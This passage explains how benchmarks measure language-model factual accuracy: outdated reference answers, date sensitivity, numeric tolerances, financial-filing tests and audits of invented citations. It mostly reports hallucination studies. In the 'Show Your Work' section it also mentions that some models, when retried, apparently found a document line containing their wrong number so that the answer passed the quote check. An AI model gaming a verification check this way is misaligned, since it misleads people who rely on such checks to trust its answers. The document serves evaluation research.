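- The **temporal alignment gap** is the model's accuracy against the world minus its accuracy against the benchmark. It gave 30 + 20 = 50 current answers, but the benchmark would credit it with 30 + 8 = 38, so the gap is 12 points.

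In the real data, the drift score was 24% for Natural Questions, 28% for SelfAware, 37% for both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% for BoolQ. These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, so a smaller share of each whole benchmark is out of date. The evaluation misleading rate ranged from about 8% to 24%. In 70% of comparisons, the models' answers agreed more with current facts than with the benchmark.

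These figures probably overstate a real problem. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so random answers would disagree with the reference only about half the time. A 64% disagreement rate suggests that some of the disagreements come from the search or the matching. Jiang and colleagues checked 105 of the answers their search produced and found that about 90% reflected the retrieved evidence, but this check can't show whether that evidence was up to date.

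The results for GPT-4o-mini also look doubtful. On Natural Questions, its misleading rate was 24.1%, against a drift score of 24.2%. Taken literally, this means it gave the July 2025 answer to almost every question whose reference had expired, although it was released a year earlier. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the supposedly current answers from the search results, which may have made those answers resemble its own.

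Outdated documents can make a model more likely to give outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. When Qwen2.5-7B was given these passages, its agreement with current facts minus its agreement with the old reference answers fell from +2.7 points to −12.2. As with the outdated ISA guide, such answers can be faithful to the document but false.

### Do models know what year it is?

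To answer a question like the saver's, a model needs to know today's date as well as an up-to-date fact. Developers often put the date in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supplying the date changes anything beyond the year that the model states.

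Two tests measured which year the model treats as the current one. In the first, the model was asked for the year directly, with ten differently worded prompts. In the second, it was given the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", to see whether a past-tense verb ("was", "were") was more likely to come next than a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The current year implied by the model's grammar is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely.

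In 13 models with only pretraining, the year implied by the grammar was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The year the models stated was less stable at this stage. It stabilized after they were trained to follow instructions, and both measures were then within a year of the end of the training data.

The measures gave very different results when the researchers put a different year in the system prompt. They tested every year from 1900 to 2250 on a small version of OLMo 2 that they had trained to use a year given this way. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Without that training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

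Larger models from other families showed the same split to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-9B always stated the year given in its prompt, but its grammar matched that year only 1.1% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest grammar match, at 53.3%. Retraining on text with shifted dates changed the stated year, but it changed the grammar only when the new year was close to the original one. Editing the model's parameters could change either measure, but never both.

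This test was much harder than ordinary use, where a model has to adjust by a year or two rather than a century. Verb tense is also an indirect measure, and the study doesn't show that a model that uses the wrong tense will give the saver the wrong limit. It does show that asking a chatbot for the date is a poor way to check whether it will use that date, because a model could correctly give the year as 2026 and still write about 2026 as if it were in the future.

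### The same test on a different day

The date in the system prompt can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Two studies from late 2026 measured this by running the same tests with only the date changed.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on six benchmarks with every date in 2024, keeping everything else fixed. They checked that none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date. The table shows the difference between each model's scores on its best and worst dates.

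| Task | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (three benchmarks) | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

No date helped models in general. A date that raised one model's score above its yearly average was about as likely to lower another model's score as to raise it. But the date can change rankings. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Qwen3-Next led with the date set to 26 June 2024, and GPT-OSS 120B led with it set to 27 June.

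Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, a commercial model whose date they couldn't control, every day for a week in December 2025. Its score on one benchmark varied by up to 4 points. They ran each test twice a day and got the same score both times, so random variation probably doesn't explain the change.

The differences in the table look large partly because they compare the two most extreme results from a whole year, and the typical variation is smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score, or about half a point for a model that scores 65%. Rewording the system prompt had an equally large effect.

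Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, looked at individual answers as well as total scores. They gave six open models 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, using nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. For example, if 44 answers in 1,000 become wrong and 22 become right, 66 answers have switched but the score falls by only 2.2 points.

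In both studies, the date affected every model tested, and the most influential dates varied from model to model. The studies differ on how this effect compares with that of changing the batch size, the number of questions the computer processes at once. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the date more disruptive (0.78% against 0.61% for batch size). Zahran and colleagues found the two about equally disruptive, since moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers and changing the batch size switched 4.2%.

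The two studies disagree partly because one measured the spread of total scores over a year and the other counted individual answers that changed overnight. The later study's figure for two randomly chosen dates, 6.6%, is also higher than its figure for batch size.

The discrepancy is larger for GPT-OSS 20B on school mathematics. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report 12.9 points between its best and worst dates, while the largest difference Zahran and colleagues found was 4.2 points. Zahran and colleagues tried only about 15 dates, and trying more will turn up more extreme scores, but that may not explain the whole discrepancy.

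The advice in both studies for anyone comparing models is to fix the date and publish it with the score, but few do. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixed the date by default. They also read 16 published papers that used models whose prompts insert the current date, and none stated which date the model had received. When two models are tested on different days, a lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

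### Dates for things that never existed

Sometimes no date is correct because the question has a false premise, such as an event that never happened. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests this with 62,411 invented terms, events and other names, such as the "Delta Air train crash". Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and kept only the results that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models questions such as when the event took place.

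A grader doesn't need a reference date for these questions and only has to judge whether the model abstained. Expressing doubt or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining, while treating the thing as real counts as a hallucination. Since no answer can be correct, the hallucination rate is the share of all replies that fail to abstain.

On questions about dates, hallucination rates for the six models tested on the full set ranged from 1.4% for Llama 3.1 8B to 76.7% for Gemma 3 12B. Mistral 7B's rate was 23.7%, and the other three were between 8% and 13%. Google's more recent Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Jung and Gonen tested on a smaller set, hallucinated on about 14% of date questions. When they asked it directly whether the same things existed, the rate was 6% for terms and 9% for events and other names. Asking "when" implies that the thing exists, and models often answer as if it does.

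Llama's low rate is less impressive because it also abstained relatively often when asked about real things. A web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample of the invented names did exist, though leaving those out barely changed the results. The models in the test had no web access. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain correctly when they can search, probably because the search finds nothing.

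A reply that abstains can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11 of them. When asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, then described an invented 2017 train derailment near Atlanta airport.

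## How close must a number be to count as right?

A number can be nearly right, whereas a name usually either matches the reference answer or doesn't. Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,578 visitors in 2018, and for most purposes "2.1 million" is a good answer. But "£20,500" is wrong for the saver, whose limit is £20,000. A benchmark builder has to decide how much error to allow, and for which questions.

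### Why numbers resist simple marking

Rounding causes the simplest problem. A program that compares text rejects "89%" when the reference answer is "88.9%". *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test about Nigeria with mostly numerical answers from official statistics, gives its automated grader this pair as an example of a match.

Units matter more than closeness. In a table headed "in millions", 3,145 means 3.145 billion. A rate that goes from 5% to 6% has risen by 1 percentage point, or by 20% in relative terms, so a reply of "1%" is right if it means percentage points and wrong if it means relative change.

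Two official figures can also differ because they measure different things. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Statistics Netherlands. One table may count biomass as green energy while another leaves it out, and the method for calculating electricity prices in the consumer price index changed in 2023.

Statistical offices also revise their figures. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) found that the US jobs figure for a given month changes 12.9 times on average after its first release, and the real GDP figure changes 10.3 times. Consumer price figures change about five times, but by tiny amounts. A grader may therefore need to know which release a question refers to, as well as which month or quarter.

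Some answers have to be calculated from other facts, and people may disagree about the method. One SimpleQA Verified question asks how long P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India. He served from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986, which is 1 year and 161 days, or 1 year and 162 days if both the first and last days count.

### The ranges in SimpleQA Verified

The original SimpleQA told its grader that a number had to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an accepted range for each question. They sorted 201 numerical questions into four classes:

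| Type of answer | Accepted range | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature, such as mathematical constants | Exact match | 89 (44%) |
| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000, such as lengths and vote counts | About 1% either side | 84 (42%) |
| Very large quantities, generally over 10,000, such as national budgets | About 5% either side | 12 (6%) |
| Codes, identifiers and obvious data errors | None, because they are not quantities | 16 (8%) |

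One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The grader accepts any answer within one per cent of that, which is a range of about 8,199 to 8,365. An answer of 8,333 is therefore right under the new rule, though it was wrong under the old one.

On the 1,073 questions left at that stage, the new ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 with no change in the model. Because the model attempts nearly every question, the 1.9-point gain means about 20 more of its answers counted as right. For comparison, its final lead over GPT-5 was 3.3 points.

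Before setting the ranges, Haas and colleagues removed numerical questions whose sources disagreed too much. A language model that could run code compared SimpleQA's reference answer with the cited web pages and with answers from models that could search. The team dropped 44 questions because the sources pointed to figures more than 5% from the reference answer.

That check allows larger errors than most of the marking does. If a source had put the number of UN Volunteers at 8,600, which is 3.8% too high, the question could have stayed in the test, but a model that answered 8,600 would have been marked wrong.

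The classes also create odd jumps. A count of 10,000 gets a 1% margin, which allows an error of 100, but a slightly larger count gets a 5% margin, which allows an error of about 500. Haas and colleagues did not always follow these percentages. For the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour, 105 km, they gave a range of 103 to 107 km, or about 2% either side. The model in their example answered 103 km, which a strict 1% margin would have excluded.

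### Choosing a margin

Other benchmarks use very different margins. *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of questions about World Bank economic reports, allows 1%. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ten benchmarks and models for reading charts that all use 5%. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test of nuclear science, allows 15%. An answer of £20,500 to the saver's question would fail at 1% but pass at 5% and 15%.

The margin of error a test allows can greatly affect scores. *QCBench* (2025) found that widening it on a set of chemistry problems raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from about 17% to 43%. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, but scores from tests with different margins are hard to compare.

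Percentage margins work badly when the reference answer is near zero. If unemployment rose by 0.2 percentage points, a 1% margin would reject an answer of 0.21. The code printed in *NuclearQAv2* divides the error by the reference answer, so when the reference answer is zero, the division fails and the code marks every answer wrong, including zero.

A percentage tolerance also works poorly for coordinates. Lilongwe's longitude is about 33.8 degrees, and 1% of that is roughly 36 km on the ground. Haas and colleagues set a much narrower range for the Lilongwe question.

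*TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark on Earth-system data, combines several limits. If *y* is the reference answer, the largest error it allows is

*λ* = max(*a*, *r* × |*y*|, *f*),

where *a* is a fixed amount, *r* is a percentage and *f* is a minimum set for that kind of quantity. Suppose *a* is 0.05, *r* is 1% and *f* is zero. For the rise of 0.2 points in unemployment, the fixed amount is larger, so any answer from 0.15 to 0.25 passes. For a population of 10 million, the percentage is larger and allows an error of 100,000.

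### Near misses and invented figures

A number within the accepted range may still be invented. When asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model gave 2,111,532 and attributed it to official figures from the Association of Leading Visitor Attractions. This is only 46 below the reference answer, so Haas and colleagues' new grader accepts it. If the reference answer is right, the model's attribution is false, even though the number is an excellent estimate of attendance.

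The accepted range for that question is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model that knew only the rough size of the crowd could make up "2,143,906" and get full marks. The more honest answer, "around 2 million", would probably get none, because it is just outside the range and the grader's instructions treat a similar reply ("around 100k" for a reference answer of 120,000) as not attempted.

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve and Carnegie Mellon University, shows one way such figures can arise. The economists asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for historical US statistics without letting it search. It recalled unemployment since 1990 closely, but its figures for GDP growth seemed to mix the first published estimate with later revisions. When it was asked for the revised figures for 1980 to 2019, its answers were best described as a weighted average,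 with 41% of the weight on the first estimate and 59% on the revised one. If growth was first estimated at 2% and later revised to 3%, this would give about 2.6%, a figure that may never have been published.

Requiring an exact match would catch many invented digits but would reject reasonable rounding. A benchmark could instead report exact matches and near misses separately, or state the required precision in each question, as with dates.

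The right margin also depends on what the number is for. A 1% error in the castle's attendance is about 21,000 people and does little harm. A 1% error in the ISA limit is £200, and a similar error in a tax return could mean paying the wrong amount. If the range were set by size alone, the £20,000 limit would fall in SimpleQA Verified's 5% class, and an answer of £20,500 would count as correct. The limit belongs in the exact class because it is set by law, but whoever sets the range has to notice this.

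### Misremembered, misread or miscalculated

A wrong number can come from memory, from misreading a document or from a faulty calculation. Suppose that a company's revenue rose from $80 million to $100 million, an increase of 25%. If the model shows the figures it used, a grader can often see what went wrong:

| Model's answer | Figures used | Calculation | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $80m to $100m, up 20% | Right | Wrong | Miscalculation: it divided the rise by the new revenue |
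| From $80m to $90m, up 12.5% | One wrong | Right | A figure misread, or misremembered if there was no document |
| From $80m to $90m, up 25% | One wrong | Wrong | Two errors that cancel out |

A grader that checked only the percentage would accept the last answer.

If the model doesn't show its figures, a tester can look for the source of a wrong answer by asking again with more information. If the model answers wrongly from memory but correctly once it has the company's report, the problem was probably memory. If the answer is still wrong, the tester can supply the two revenue figures and ask only for the growth rate. Another wrong answer suggests that the model miscalculated, while a right one suggests that it had misread the report.

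Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, tested memory alone by asking only for revenue, which companies publish directly. They avoided financial ratios because a wrong ratio could come from recall or arithmetic. Their 197,011 questions covered 17,621 companies listed in the United States. They counted an answer as right if it was less than 10% off, and called any other numerical answer a hallucination. Llama 3 70B was right for 54% of companies for 2017 but only 6% for 1995. The trend over time was similar for GPT-4o with margins of 5% and 20%. These are older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

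*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) examined medical calculations scored with a 5% margin. Models made arithmetic slips, took values from the wrong hospital admission, and used a different version of a formula from the benchmark's. In the open-book version of the test, GLM-4.6V's mistakes in recalling formulas almost disappeared. Its remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic and in finding the right values in the patient's notes.

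Arithmetic errors are more common in some studies than in others, largely because the tasks differ. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests everyday calculations, 33% of errors were in calculation and another 35% in rounding or precision. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), which uses long financial documents, only 5 of 100 errors were arithmetic, and misunderstanding the document was the most common problem. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) attributed 7 of 50 errors to calculation. More often, the model understood the concept but applied the wrong formula or contract rule.

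An error labelled as a calculation error may not be a mistake in arithmetic. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) checked the results of a contest on financial reports that sorted errors into structural, extraction and calculation. In one group of questions, the value that a model had to "calculate" followed directly from the value the company had reported, so it involved no separate arithmetic. The two joint winners each made 14 errors in this group. In the whole task, one had only three errors labelled structural or extraction and the other had only two, so at least 11 and 12 of these errors, respectively, must have been labelled calculation. The winners had 25 calculation errors between them, so at least 23 of those (92%) were not slips in arithmetic that the questions required.

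### Tests on company filings

American companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suit such tests because they contain many precise figures. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes an influential early example, FinanceBench, a 2023 test with more than 10,000 questions.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested whether small open models could copy a number correctly. Its 1,000 questions cover 90 recent filings, and the reference answers come from machine-readable tags that companies attach to their figures. For each question, the model is given three pages and must return the number, its scale (such as millions), the page and a word-for-word quote. A program then checks that the quote is on that page and contains the number, so an approximate figure fails. The test ignores plus and minus signs because companies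 print negative numbers inconsistently, so it can't catch a loss reported as a profit.

Ten models answered between 17% and 83% of the answerable questions correctly. They also gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong column or period, and 13% were for the wrong item.

One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. The model quoted the right line, which contains four numbers, but chose −2,874 million instead of 3,145 million. A wider margin wouldn't help with such errors, or with confusing thousands and millions, which makes an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand.

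Nandula also told models which check they had failed and let them try again. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. For Phi-4, 16 of 177 retried answers became wrong answers with a valid quote, so some models probably just found a line that contained their number. An AI assistant checked samples of the questions, and Nandula did not verify all of its work.

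*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses harder questions and includes larger models. Its 7,500 questions ask about a single passage, compare companies or follow one company over several years. Even with the right passages supplied, GPT-5 with web search got 43% to 44% of each type fully correct, compared with 83% to 92% for human experts. To be fully correct, an answer had to be complete as well as accurate. On questions about a single passage, 41% of GPT-5's answers were partly correct, meaning they left something out but had no factual errors, and only 15% were incorrect.

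Checking that the right numbers appear is not enough. In one example, a model gave two correct percentages for a company's revenue, 70% and 65%, but swapped the years, which reversed the trend.

### Tests on official statistics

In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to fetch figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The 30 tasks included finding the gap between men's and women's unemployment rates. An answer counted as right if it fell within a margin set for that task to suit the published unit. Necula saved the data on 31 August 2026 so that later revisions couldn't change the reference answers, and checked that the live figures still matched when the programs ran.

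To count as right, an answer needed the right dataset, categories, unit and numbers. With only the task and the name of the dataset, Claude got 28% of 90 attempts right. Adding a description of the dataset's codes raised this to 51%, mostly by preventing Claude from choosing the wrong categories, and allowing up to three tries raised it to 77%. When Claude had three tries but no error messages, 21 attempts still failed. Seven of these had the wrong unit and only two failed because of the numbers alone, so accepting a wider margin of error would have made at most two more answers count as right.

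The instructions mattered far more. In an earlier run, Necula hadn't told the model how to label units and rankings, although the grader required a particular form. With three tries and error messages, the model scored 53% in that run, compared with 77% in the later one. Most of the difference came from correct answers that the grader rejected because of their format.

Lageweg and colleagues built a much larger test from 2,241 Statistics Netherlands tables. Models have to find the right table and write a database query that returns the requested figures. On the English questions, GPT-6 Sol gave a completely correct result only 10% of the time, or 11% when differences in layout were ignored. It scored 0.52 on numeric F1, which gives partial credit based on the share of returned numbers that are right and the share of expected numbers that are returned.

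The same reply can score very differently on these measures. If a question requires two figures and the model returns both plus one that wasn't needed, two thirds of the numbers in the reply are right and none is missing. The reply's numeric F1 is 0.8, but it gets no credit on a measure that requires the whole result to be correct.

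## Does the cited source exist, and does it support the claim?

A good number can come with a false source, as the model's visitor figure for Edinburgh Castle did. Readers use citations to decide whether to trust an answer, so researchers test the citations as well. There are three things to check:

1. The source exists.
2. The citation gives its details correctly, including the authors, year, title and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
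3. The text of the source supports the claim.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that coffee after lunch shortens adults' sleep by 40 minutes, and cites "Afternoon Coffee and Adult Sleep" by Okafor and Lind (2019). In this invented example, the article exists and the citation's details are correct. But Okafor and Lind only asked people how well they slept, and didn't measure how long. A program that looks up references would approve the citation, although the article doesn't support the claim.

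A claim can also be true when the cited source doesn't support it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that put the efficacy of a Covid vaccine at about 91% and cited an article by its number in PubMed, a medical database. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial, but the number belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, has its grader judge each claim twice, once using only the sources the report cited and once using all the available evidence. Confirmation from a source the report didn't cite can improve the verdict on the claim's truth but not the verdict on its citation.

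### How programs check that a source exists

A program usually starts by splitting a reference into its parts and searching for the title in bibliographic databases. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, built one that searches DBLP, a computer science bibliography, then Google Scholar and then the wider web. Cited titles often contain typing or scanning errors, so the program accepts a close match. One common measure of closeness is

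similarity = 1 − *d* / *m*,

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and *m* is the length of the longer title. Xu and colleagues treat a reference as invalid if no title they find has a similarity above 0.9.

Suppose the chatbot had written "Afternoon Coffee and Child Sleep". Turning "Adult" into "Child" changes 4 of the title's 32 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/32 = 0.875, and the reference is invalid.

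*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) uses a different rule, which gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The title's points depend on the share of distinct words in the two titles that appear in both. Here four of the six words do, which earns 40 points. With the right authors and year, the reference scores 80, the minimum for Naser to count it as confirmed, although the same mistake makes it invalid in the other audit.

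Both methods can fail to catch a citation that has a real title but the wrong authors. Xu and colleagues compare only titles. Naser's rule gives 80 points for a perfect title match and the right year, even if every author is invented.

False alarms are common too. When Xu and colleagues ran their program on published papers, it flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand and found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites, code or other non-academic sources. Only 739 were invalid, and 136 of those were real works with wrong details. Jeong's first check overstated the number of invented sources more than tenfold, because it counted a source as missing whenever a database temporarily refused a request.

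Web links need a different check, because a dead link may once have worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They counted a link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none. The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as hallucinated may have led to real pages. An invented link that happens to lead to a working page would not be counted as hallucinated.

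### How often models invent sources

Four audits from 2026 give very different rates:

| Audit | What the models did | Sources that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models listed papers in 40 areas of computer science | 14% to 95% of references |
| Naser | 10 models recommended papers in four academic fields | 11% to 57% of references |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 models and research agents answered questions using web search | 3% to 13% of links |
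| Jeong | 3 models answered medical research questions using databases | 0.7% of citations overall |

Xu and colleagues collected 331,809 references, about half of which were invalid. The share of invalid references was lowest for DeepSeek's model, at 14%, and highest for Tencent's Hunyuan, at 95%. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A manual check of 400 references that the program had marked as invalid confirmed that 392 were invalid.

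In Naser's audit of 69,557 references, the rate was lowest for GPT-5-mini (11%) and highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 (57%). Newer models did not always have lower rates. GPT-5-mini improved on GPT-4o-mini (45%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (49%).

Naser also found that comparing answers from several models is a simple way to filter out invented references. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models gave. Models tend to invent different titles but cite the same well-known papers. However, the filter also removes real papers that are less famous.

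Rao and colleagues studied ordinary models with search and two deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports. About 10.7% of the agents' links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% of the other models' links. However, Google's agent produced nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and its rate was 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than for most of the ordinary models.

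Jeong's overall rate of 0.7% also hides a difference between the three models. Two almost never invented an identifier, but about 15% of the identifiers GLM-5.1 gave did not exist. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers. GLM-5.1 cited so little that this barely affected the overall rate.

### Why the rates differ so much

**The prompt** has a large effect on how often models invent references. Xu and colleagues told each model to provide exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and not to return an empty list. A model that could produce only six suitable papers when asked for ten would have to invent four or break the instructions, so its error rate is partly due to having no way to abstain. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use. In Naser's audit, models gave no formal citations when they were asked the same questions without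 a request for references.

The subject matters because models have learned some literatures better than others. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the average rate ranged from 29% for research on language processing to 80% for digital libraries. In Naser's, it was 27% for language processing and AI and 50% for structural engineering. Models have particular difficulty with recent papers. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Many papers from 2025 appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

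The threshold for counting a reference as a hallucination can change the result even when the references stay the same. Naser's main figures use a threshold of 80 points, with anything below it counted as a hallucination. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts GPT-4o-mini's rate from 45% to 17%, and the rate for all ten models together from 42% to 17%. The range across models shrinks from 11–57% to 9–24%.

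The lower figures are probably closer to the share of cited papers that don't exist. Naser had an AI model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 were real. So most of the "hallucinations" in the main figures were probably real papers with inaccurate details.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from **search access**. On average, 52.7% of references were invalid without search and 54.8% with it, and GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59%. But they switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so their test can't separate the two effects. They also used OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and they acknowledge that its settings may not activate the companies' own search tools. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often models give invalid references when they actually search.

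Rao and colleagues found much lower rates of invented sources in models that used their developers' own search tools. But they counted web links instead of academic references and asked different questions, so search may not explain the whole gap.

SourceCheckup (2025), an earlier study of medical answers, supports the idea that search helps. According to Rao and colleagues, it found that only 40% to 70% of links from models without search were valid, and concluded that models with retrieval avoid inventing links. Rao and colleagues' own results suggest that this conclusion was too optimistic. For four of OpenAI's models with search, the archive had no copy of any dead link, which suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of taking them from search results.

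Checking links before showing them to the user can remove most of the dead ones. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and looks it up in the archive. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the shares for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell below 1%. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. It also can't check whether a working page supports the claim.

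### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references get past authors and reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025, and reported that 295 contain at least one invented reference. The figure is widely quoted. The study appeared in ACL's proceedings in July 2026.

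Sakai and colleagues extracted about 742,000 references and looked up those that appeared to cite work from ACL conferences or arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. They found no match for at least one reference in each of 2,950 papers. They then checked these papers by hand and confirmed an invented reference in 295, or one in ten. They counted a reference as invented if they found no such work, or found a similar one but at least two important details were wrong.

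The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, had 154, or 3.7% of all its papers. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only some of the references.

Some of these references may not have come from a language model. Authors also copy mistakes from reference software and from each other. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers and traced it to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers.

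Their study of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security also shows how common such errors were before chatbots. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference, and the rate changed little from year to year. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase, but it can't show which references a model wrote.

Other fields show similar growth. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which covers 111 million references in about 2.5 million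 papers, estimates that roughly 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025.

Conferences have begun to penalise authors for invented references. In 2026, ACL issued a statement on rejection without review for papers that contain them. Automated checks often raise false alarms, so a person needs to confirm that a reference is invented before a conference rejects the paper.

### Real papers with wrong details

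A citation can identify a real paper but get its details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three models with web search: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave the models the title and one or two authors for each of 931 real papers and asked for a complete record in BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. They checked up to nine fields in each record, including the authors, year, journal, page numbers and DOI.

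The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of records were right in every field. The average record had about eight applicable fields, so if errors had been scattered at random, only about 23% of records would have been free of them (0.836 to the power of about eight). The actual share was much higher because errors tended to cluster in the same records, often when the model had described a different paper or a different version of the same one.

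Only 1.8% of all fields were invented, while 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right and 1.0% came from another source. For their main figures, Rao and Callison-Burch counted the authors as correct if the first author's surname matched, which was true of about 91% of records. When they used a stricter check that required every surname to match, the figure fell to 80%.

Search did not make up for a lack of prior knowledge. The models searched for 97% of the papers, but got only 65.0% of fields right for papers from 2025 and 2026, compared with 92.7% for famous papers. For page numbers, accuracy was 41% for the recent papers and 93% for the famous ones.

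One remedy is to stop the model from writing the bibliographic record. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 papers, such as a surname, a topic and a year. With ordinary web search, 28% of its records were perfect. This rose to 47% when the model could search DBLP but had to write the record itself, and to 83% when a program copied the record from DBLP after the model had chosen the paper.

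Most of the remaining errors in that last test were accurate records of the wrong paper, because some descriptions matched several papers. With web search alone, the model also made plausible mistakes, such as changing the unfamiliar name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad".

### Citation recall and citation precision

To check whether a source supports a claim, a grader has to read the source and compare the two. ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues released in 2023, introduced two measures for doing this across a whole answer.

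**Citation recall** is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations taken together. A sentence with no citation counts as unsupported.

**Citation precision** is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation counts if its sentence is fully supported and the source either supports the sentence on its own or is needed in combination with the other cited sources.

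Suppose a chatbot writes five sentences about an invented museum, with six citations, A to F:

| Sentence | What the sources contain | Sentence supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931. [A] | A gives that year | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It has 40 galleries. [B, C] | B gives that number; C is about the café | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Attendance doubled from 2010 to 2020. [D, E] | D gives the 2010 figure and E the 2020 figure | Yes | 2 of 2 |
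| Entry is free. [F] | F offers free entry only to children | No | 0 of 1 |
| It is the largest museum in the region. | No source | No | None |

Three of the five sentences are supported, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations are useful, so citation precision is 67%. Removing the link to the café would raise precision to 80% without changing recall.

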